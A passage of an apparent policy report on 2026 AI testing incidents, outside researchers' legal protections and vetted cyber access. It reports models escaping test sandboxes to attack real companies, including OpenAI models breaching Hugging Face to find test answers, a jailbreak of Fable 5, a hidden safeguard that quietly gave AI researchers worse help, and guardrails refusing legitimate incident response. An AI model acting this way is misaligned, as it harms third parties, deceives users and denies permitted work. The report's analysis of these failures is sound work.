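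Anthropic changed its mind about how much the models' behaviour had also contributed to the incidents. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 had strong evidence that it was online and continued. When Anthropic's researchers replayed that run with clearer evidence, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

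Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30%. The researchers are cautious about these figures because the new setting really was a simulation. They also found that the research model, which had stopped its attack when it recognised a real target, usually continued when they reran it from earlier points, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

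Constantin argues that one misconfigured environment shows a problem with managing a supplier, whereas four labs separately losing control of their models would have been evidence of what the models can do. The misconfiguration was necessary for the incidents, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all of them. But the supplier's mistake also exposed reckless model behaviour that Anthropic's own pre-release tests had not revealed.

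### One incident or many?

Irregular has tried to play down the affair. In an August post, it attributed the problem to a single test scenario and said that the labs' later disclosures were not "materially separate incidents". It also argued that the attacks reveal little about the models, because the target lacked common protections and most frontier models could easily have exploited it.

Security specialists interviewed by the news site The Record for *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* criticized the company's post. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents, and that the post had no dates and nothing an outsider could test. Irregular had also given several explanations for the matching name, including human error and the constant creation of new websites, and these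 explanations call for different remedies. The company said it had no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems, but this assurance covered only the labs and not the companies their models had attacked.

Irregular's defence is partly fair. Irregular says in its post that it focused on one scenario because the labs had already described the rest, and that it had made sure the affected parties were notified. It puts the rate of incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. This fits Anthropic's first count of six in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, although not all of those runs used Irregular's environment and the review had missed some that had internet access.

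A low rate is less reassuring when a company runs so many tests. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident is 63% over 10,000 runs and above 99% over 50,000. Irregular's claim about a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. The evidence suggests that the incidents had a common cause, an open internet connection, but involved several victims and several kinds of attack.

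The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar accident in July and handled it better. It had deliberately given models internet access to download tools, and some of them went beyond the simulated network. OpenAI's account lists 19 such events, of which two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved a different lab's model. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. In early August the institute published a technical report that named the models, counted the events and gave times, and promised an independent review.

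### Who pays the testers

Irregular gets its business from the companies it tests, which gives it a reason to protect their reputations. It says it delayed its August post until all the relevant customers had commented in public, out of respect for their own procedures. Google had not yet commented when the post appeared, and the post did not mention Google. Contractors usually leave such announcements to their customers, so this does not prove bad faith. But the public learned about each incident when the lab concerned chose to disclose it or when a journalist found out.

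The incidents don't seem to have hurt Irregular's business much. In September Globes reported that Irregular was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, in a round led by Greenoaks Capital and Thrive Capital, a major investor in OpenAI. Irregular's other co-founder, Omer Nevo, responded to the criticism in *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026), saying that the company had lost no clients, that its relationships with them had grown stronger and that they wanted it to lead joint research on safer testing. The labs may have concluded that they were better off with an experienced firm that had learned from a mistake than with a new one. The same facts also suggest that a tester can fail badly at containment without losing business.

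Commissioned testers have a good argument for working under contract to a lab, since only the lab can give them an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The lab also has reason to want accurate tests, because it will suffer if a dangerous ability surfaces after release. These are better reasons to trust the results than to trust what the public is told about them. Researchers without a contract are freer to publish, but an independent security firm wins customers by finding alarming flaws, so it may be tempted to exaggerate them, while a paid tester might be tempted to play them down.

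Changing how testers are paid would not have closed Irregular's internet connection. The AI Security Institute is a public body, and its models also gained access they should not have had. In *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (Semafor, 2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that making sure a model cannot get online is a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of Gray Swan, thought that even a tester who followed every existing best practice would probably need new ones.

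Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a better way to contain them, according to Semafor's source. Tests without internet access may understate what a model can do, because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It has also signed an agreement for METR, which is funded by donations, to investigate its four incidents. METR's staff can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview Anthropic employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, far longer than outside testers usually get with a new model.

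## What legal and commercial barriers do outside testers face?

Testers hired by a lab have its permission to attack the model. Researchers without a contract usually have only an ordinary customer account, and its terms often forbid the tests they want to run. Researchers who break those terms can lose the account and, in the United States, may be sued.

### Terms of service and account bans

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company agrees to its terms of service, including a usage policy that typically prohibits jailbreaks and attempts to get hateful, abusive or false material out of a model. Safety researchers have to do these things to find out whether the guardrails work. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found such prohibitions at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and Inflection. They accept that the companies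 wrote these rules to deter malicious users.

A company can enforce its terms by closing a user's account, which also ends any other research that depends on it. The paper reports suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but leaves out most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. It does describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, one of its 23 authors, who helped to show that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is hard when the company has also blocked the user's credit card and email address. Midjourney's terms also warned that if a user's copyright infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

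Fear of a ban also changes what people study. Some researchers waited for others to go first, chose milder tests than they thought necessary, or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so it cannot show how common the problem is. It also leaves out anyone who gave up on such research.

Account bans help to explain why so much red teaming used Meta's Llama-2. Its weights were open, so researchers could run it on their own computers, where breaking a usage policy would not get an account closed. But the model still had legal conditions, including a licence term that ended a user's right to the model if they used its output in intellectual property litigation.

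### Anti-hacking and copyright law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Some violations are also crimes. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are entitled to obtain information do not exceed their access merely by doing so for a forbidden purpose. It is less clear how the law treats a customer who gets a model to ignore its guardrails.

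In one example from Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI tried to have The New York Times's copyright lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A volunteer probably couldn't afford the lawyers that a large newspaper can hire to answer such an allegation.

Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing. It also may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias or false medical claims, because these are not security flaws in the usual sense.

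Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years, and researchers asked for one to cover studies of the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. The office denied the request in October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported.

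The Copyright Office's reasoning helped researchers more than its decision did. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the office concluded that section 1201 does not apply to three common practices, so researchers needed no exemption for them: using prompts to get past guardrails, opening a new account after a ban, and exceeding a limit on the number of requests. Researchers can cite this opinion if a company threatens them under section 1201, but it does not protect them from claims under the CFAA or for breach of contract. Breaking encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security probably remains illegal.

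The U.S. Copyright Office is considering a new round of exemptions. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, petitions were due in August 2026, and supporters of new exemptions must submit their evidence by 7 December. The office has sorted the proposals into ten classes but does not say in its overview whether AI research is among them. It plans to renew every existing exemption except a contested one for repairing medical devices. Renewed exemptions would last from October 2027 to October 2030.

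### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises to good-faith researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue them. Under a technical safe harbor, it promises not to suspend their accounts or otherwise block their work. Researchers need both, because a company that promises not to sue can still stop their work by suspending their accounts. The proposal covers research into every kind of flaw, including outputs that usage policies forbid.

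The team compared the policies of seven companies as they stood in early 2024.

| Company | Security bug bounty | Safe harbor | Explains enforcement decisions | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Partial | No | Partial |
| Google | Yes | No | Partial | No |
| Anthropic | No | Partial | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Partial | No | No |
| Cohere | No | Partial | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | Partial | Partial |
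| Midjourney | No | No | No | Partial |

The safe harbors at Meta and Anthropic protected only traditional security research, such as work on unauthorised access to accounts. Both companies also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher who followed every rule could therefore still depend on the judgement of a company embarrassed by the findings. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its API but did not explicitly promise legal protection.

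In return for protection, researchers would have to obey the law, follow the company's disclosure policy, respect privacy, and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. Anyone who broke these conditions would lose the protection, and a court could make the final decision. The promise would not cover criminal liability. In some places, for instance, generating certain images is a crime even as a test, and only a government can change that.

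A technical safe harbor is harder to run because the company has to exempt researchers from its filters without exempting attackers. Longpre and colleagues propose two solutions. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, give them access that the company can trace, and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta already had a similar arrangement with the University of Michigan for social media data. Under this plan, though, companies might choose only a few partners and exclude their critics. Alternatively, companies could keep suspending suspicious accounts but let researchers appeal, ideally to independent reviewers.

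More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published the team's summary, notes that the scope remained somewhat ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still reported that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection, but it relied on the 2024 comparison, so it is weak evidence about any later changes.

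### Bug bounties and HackerOne's framework

Companies with bug bounties pay outsiders who report flaws, and many of these programmes include a safe harbor. GitHub, for example, promises not to sue researchers or report them to the police if they break its bounty rules by accident or in good faith. AI companies began with similar programmes for ordinary software flaws. In March 2025 OpenAI raised its top payment for security reports from $20,000 to $100,000, but that programme did not pay for jailbreaks.

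OpenAI and Anthropic also ran separate bounties in 2025 that offered up to $25,000 for a general way past their guardrails on biological weapons and similar dangers. OpenAI selected the participants and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. A researcher who joins a programme like this gets permission to test and perhaps money, but gives up control over publication, much as OpenAI's contracted assessors do. This restriction is reasonable when the finding could help someone build a weapon, but it would be much harder to justify for a finding about bias.

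HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, has tried to fill the gap in legal protection for research into flaws in a model's behaviour. In January 2026 it published a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it recognise good-faith AI research as authorised, promise not to take legal action, exempt researchers from some restrictive terms of service, and support them if a third party makes a claim. This authorisation matters because the CFAA prohibits accessing computers without authorisation.

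HackerOne's framework follows several earlier proposals, including *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). It covers attempts to bypass guardrails and tests for unintended outputs. On the "sole discretion" problem, HackerOne says that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith and may not withdraw protection retroactively.

Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas HackerOne turns on its older one for ordinary software by default in new programmes. The AI safe harbor applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls, and adopting it does not expand the list of systems that researchers may test. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but its announcement does not list the companies that have adopted the AI version. The announcement also does not mention account suspensions, so the framework is closer to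 a legal safe harbor than a technical one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* renewed the call for both kinds in the same month. It rejects blanket immunity and would require researchers to disclose flaws responsibly and not misuse sensitive information. It also notes that companies can already make these promises in contracts, without a new law.

### Who gets vetted access

AI companies have done more to give security professionals access to powerful models than to protect people who test the models themselves. Their vetted access programmes relax some guardrails for users who pass identity and security checks. OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. It now calls the programme Daybreak and added two tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has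 had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Who can apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking reported vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and work on attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids |
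| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some earlier models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests with fewer refusals on the newest models; access to specialised cyber models |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a paid plan and government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Approval covers independent bug bounty work, but work for clients needs separate permission. Anthropic normally logs members' activity to monitor for misuse. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

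OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, pay for a plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval. In August, OpenAI allowed no appeals against a failed verification. It also removed some individuals' access after discovering a technical error in its checks. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

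Individuals now get less access from OpenAI than from Anthropic. Anthropic's lowest tier includes Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyone without Red approval, and individuals cannot apply for it. Even Red members need further permission to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI at first limited that model to a few approved customers because it could make cyberattacks much worse if misused, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026).

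Small firms face extra requirements. A testing company without a recognised credential can still get Anthropic's Red Team Access, but it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply evidence of recent work. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also gave reasons for refusing organisations, such as a risk that a government could force them to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

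These programmes don't help people who study other dangers. Anthropic's approval changes only its cyber safeguards, so a biologist testing whether Claude gives dangerous laboratory advice still meets the same filters. OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't give security researchers permission to attack the company's own chatbot either, because it limits members to systems that they own or have explicit authorisation to test.

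### Can a company tell a tester from an attacker?

The companies check identities because they often cannot judge a request by its wording. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". That person could be a programmer who wants to fix them or a thief who stole the code and wants to exploit them. Anthropic says that much legitimate security work overlaps with the requests its filters block.

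Companies have good reason not to trust everyone who claims to be a tester. An identity check gives a company someone to hold responsible and makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name, although it cannot reveal what applicants intend. But the need for caution does not justify every exclusion. A company could let independent researchers it has verified appeal when its software makes a mistake.

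Security companies reply that criminals do not face the same restrictions, SecurityBrief reports. Mark Lambert of the security firm ArmorCode said that attackers "have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". His firm has access through Anthropic's programme, so he was praising vetted access as well as criticising the earlier limits. In 2024, before these programmes existed, Longpre and colleagues made the related point that if bans deter honest researchers more than malicious ones, the honest ones will stop looking for flaws that attackers are already using. Defenders ran into this problem on a larger scale during 2026, when guardrails blocked some of their urgent work.

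Other critics worry about how much power vetting gives the labs. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Claude Mythos Preview. Security firms now compete partly on their access to models, and the labs make money from granting it. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) acknowledged the concern in April, saying it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". At the time, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Since then, Anthropic has opened its programme to individuals, and OpenAI has restricted its newest cyber tools to organisations.

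Vetted access is similar to the advance approval that Longpre and colleagues proposed, except that the companies still decide who gets it. Cost can also be an obstacle. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits and open-source maintainers to request subsidised access, but does not guarantee it.

### One flaw under different rules

Suppose Ana, a programmer with no job or contract in AI, is using a commercial chatbot when it gives dangerous fasting advice to a user who appears to be 14. She wants to know how often this happens, so she needs to pose as a teenager in several hundred conversations.

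Ana's first conversation probably broke no rule, and she can publish it because she has signed no confidentiality agreement. But if the usage policy forbids attempts to produce content that promotes eating disorders, she would be breaking it on purpose with her planned tests, and the company could close her account. She could ask for permission first, but she may never hear back, as happened to some applicants to the access programmes that Longpre and colleagues examined.

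A tester who finds that a chatbot gives bad fasting advice would probably worry about the law more than she should. In the Copyright Office's view, her prompts do not violate section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The chatbot's developer could still try to sue her under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or for breach of contract. The Justice Department's policy against prosecuting good-faith security research might not cover her, because bad fasting advice is not a security flaw. But the penalties that Longpre and colleagues document for AI safety researchers are account suspensions, not lawsuits.

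An ordinary security bounty is unlikely to cover the fasting advice. If Ana had instead found that the chatbot revealed other customers' messages, she could normally report it under the bounty's safe harbor and might be paid. She would have to stop testing once she had confirmed the leak, without collecting more private data.

If the company had adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor and included the chatbot in its programme, Ana could test in good faith with a promise that the company would not sue her. An automatic filter might still suspend her account halfway through, and she would need someone at the company to restore it. Vetted access would not help, since it is for cybersecurity work and her tests concern fasting advice.

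If the company invited Ana into a private testing programme, she might get free access to the model and a contact who could fix the flaw. She would have to read the contract carefully, because a non-disclosure clause could let the company decide whether parents heard about her results.

She could also download an open-weight model and run the same conversations on her own computer, where no company could ban her and she could repeat the test as often as she liked. But her results would not show how often the commercial chatbot gives this advice to real teenagers.

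## What happened in 2026 when guardrails and export controls hit defenders?

In the summer of 2026, professional security teams faced some of the same obstacles as independent testers. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days after outsiders reported a way past its guardrails. In July, guardrails on Anthropic's models blocked a company that was investigating a break-in. Both cases bear on the claim that safety rules can make AI less safe, but neither is straightforward evidence for it.

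### Fable 5 and its filters

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected companies, through its Project Glasswing programme, because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On June 9 Anthropic released two successors that share one underlying model. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went to the public with much stricter guardrails.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the guardrails work. Small AI systems called classifiers check each conversation and block requests that look like harmful security tasks. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" means that someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected it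 to frustrate users.

The complaints began within a day. One researcher quoted in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) said that Fable rejected anything even "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post.

AI researchers had a different complaint, about a safeguard Anthropic had disclosed in its system card. The new models would recognise requests about developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. A researcher who relied on Fable 5 for such work could have got poor results and blamed the experiment. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a huge outcry. Anthropic apologised the same week and said it would openly pass these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a statement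 that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it had chosen hidden safeguards to release the model quickly, because users can probe visible ones, which therefore take longer to get right. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting such requests altogether.

### From a bug report to an export control

Anthropic's trouble with the government began at Amazon, one of its largest investors. Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's guardrails, and the company promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of every lab's frontier models. At least five other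 companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

At 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get permission before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

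Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. Officials and people close to them told reporters that the bypass opened up parts of Mythos that threatened national security, and that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level. They also thought Anthropic had dismissed the warning. One source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue, and Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

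The officials had some reason to worry. Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for the general public, and Fable 5 was the same model with filters, which Amazon had partly bypassed within days. In the first few hours, it is hard to tell whether a gap in a filter is small or the first sign of a large one.

But they also had older grievances. Anthropic had given Mythos access to a foreign telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may have been only the last of several reasons to act, so the case does not show that a modest bypass is normally enough to get a model withdrawn.

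The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that Commerce had relied on powers Congress never designed for publicly available AI systems. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, said the order appeared to be a significant new use of those powers.

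### Was it an attack or ordinary defensive work?

Anthropic privately showed the research to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a co-author of the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. The researchers had tested Fable 5 and two other Claude models on open-source code with known vulnerabilities and on new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers eventually got it to help and, with several manual steps, turned its output into scripts for testing fixes.

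Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she considers help with that work the most valuable thing AI can do for security. She predicted that any attempt to block the behaviour would make the model worse at defence.

Anthropic's tests support her claim that an attacker would have gained little. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

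Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, thought this last ability had alarmed the White House. Attackers can use such a demonstration as a blueprint, but security teams use it to understand what to fix. Stamos says in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a fully automated attack.

On June 14, Stamos and other security leaders sent an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, including Moussouris and the chief executive of the security company Sophos. According to SC Media, the signatories described models in this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*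 reports that the order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered similar help.

The signatories also said that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that other models could do the same work. If GPT-5.5 was about as good as Fable 5, most defenders who lost Fable 5 could switch without losing much. The signatories' complaint is stronger for Mythos 5, which the order also took from Glasswing's defenders and which Anthropic said no other model could match. Nobody has published an estimate of how many vulnerabilities stayed open because of the 19-day gap.

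The letter is weak evidence about Amazon's research, because Moussouris's fellow signatories had not read that research. To judge it, the public has to rely mostly on Anthropic's tests and on Moussouris, an expert Anthropic chose. She is well qualified, and she also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which she was criticising.

### The price of coming back

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Lutnick said officials had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

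Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so for this technique the stricter filter probably denies an attacker very little.

Moussouris saw her prediction confirmed. She writes in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She compares the episode to the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and browsers shipped with weak encryption that attackers could break. The comparison is imperfect, because a programmer who gets a refusal knows it and can try another model,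 while most people with a weak browser didn't know its encryption was weak.

Anthropic has since loosened its filters, and the size of the change roughly indicates how many harmless requests they had been catching. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. When Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.1, it told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards, as Kelly reports on the blog of the software company Waxell. Fable 5.1 is also allowed to identify vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic would hardly have removed so many interruptions if it thought most of them were stopping attacks. But the 60% is an average across all users, and security researchers probably trigger the filters far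 more often than most.

Strict filters make misuse more expensive. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tried to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and estimated what this would cost an attacker. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attempt, and the testers found no general bypass for less than an estimated $14,000. The testers bypassed Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. One company's caution therefore has limited effect, since an attacker who gives up on Fable 5 can move on to Grok.

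### Did the order discourage reporting?

The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes, while software makers often get 90 days. If reporting a narrow bypass can lead to everyone losing access to a model, testers who depend on that model have a reason not to report what they find, and labs have a reason to fear outside testers.

There is little evidence that this has happened. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic. The joke suggests some embarrassment, but nobody there said they would hold back next time. Amazon is also a poor guide to how independent researchers behave, since few of them can reach the Treasury secretary by phone.

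Some evidence points the other way. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne channel for reporting ways past its cyber safeguards. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the channel markedly more transparent than usual. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and warn other affected companies. But the programme pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical dangers, and most other labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. At least one outside group, FAR.AI, was still testing Fable 5 and published its results on July 29.

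None of this rules out a chilling effect, because people who decide not to report a flaw rarely announce it. The order may also have changed how labs behave. Moussouris thinks every US developer now feels pressure to adopt oversensitive guardrails to avoid being the next target. An independent record of how often each lab's models refuse harmless security questions before and after June 12 could test that.

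### How Hugging Face investigated its own breach

Between July 9 and July 13, 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. They stole credentials and reached several of the company's internal systems.

Hugging Face did not yet know who was attacking it. Its AI monitoring had detected the intrusion but underrated its severity and failed to alert the staff on call, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026). Once the team responded, it had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct their order, find out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI agents did this work in hours instead of the usual days.

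The team first tried leading models through their owners' interfaces. The requests were full of real attack commands and malicious code, because a model has to read an attack to explain what it did. The guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had refused "a large part of that work".

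The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. GLM-5.2 worked out how the attacker had disguised the data it was collecting and recovered the key from fragments in the logs. The team ultimately found about four times as many stolen secrets as it had at first. Finding them mattered because a stolen password or key remains dangerous until someone replaces it.

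Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. That would have been a reason for Hugging Face to use an open-weight model even if the hosted models had processed its requests.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before an incident, but added that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It also pointed out that no usage policy had bound the attacker. At the time, it suspected that the attacker had used either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

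On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, so neither guess was right. For the test, the models ran with reduced refusals and without OpenAI's production filters. The breach is therefore not an example of criminals getting around guardrails, or of an open-weight model helping an attacker. If anything, it gives some support to guardrails, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the system-level guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI is judging its own product after the event, but the conclusion is plausible, since the models spent days doing what such filters look for.

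The case is good evidence that guardrails can obstruct urgent defensive work and that an open-weight model can take over, but it is hard to judge from it how much harm such refusals do. Hugging Face finished its investigation and has not said how much time it lost. It also had engineers who could set up a large model during an emergency and the hardware to run it, and many victims have neither. Its business is built on sharing open models, so it had a commercial interest in the story too, although the refusals are not in dispute.

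OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's own security alert on July 19 started the investigation that connected its models to the breach a day later. This makes it seem less likely that OpenAI would never have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis, a possibility raised in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

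### A government order and a company's filter

| | Fable 5 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the limit | US Commerce Department | Anthropic |
| What it stopped | All use of two models | Requests that looked like attacks |
| How long it lasted | 19 days for Fable 5 | Until the team changed models |
| Who could lift it | The government | Anthropic |
| What defenders could still use | Older Claude models, other companies' models, open-weight models | Open-weight models on their own machines |

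A company can adjust a filter within weeks, as Anthropic did with its biology safeguards, and users who dislike it can switch to another company's model. Anthropic thought the export controls were a mistake but had to obey them. The controls also affected far more people than the filters did, since almost none of Fable 5's users had anything to do with security. But the order lasted less than three weeks, while oversensitive filters can frustrate defenders for as long as a model is on sale.

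The government's export controls may have contributed to the refusals in July. Hugging Face asked Fable for help about two weeks after Anthropic had tightened its filters to get the controls lifted. But the controls were probably not the main cause, because Opus also refused and security researchers had complained about Fable 5's filters since its release.

### What companies have offered since

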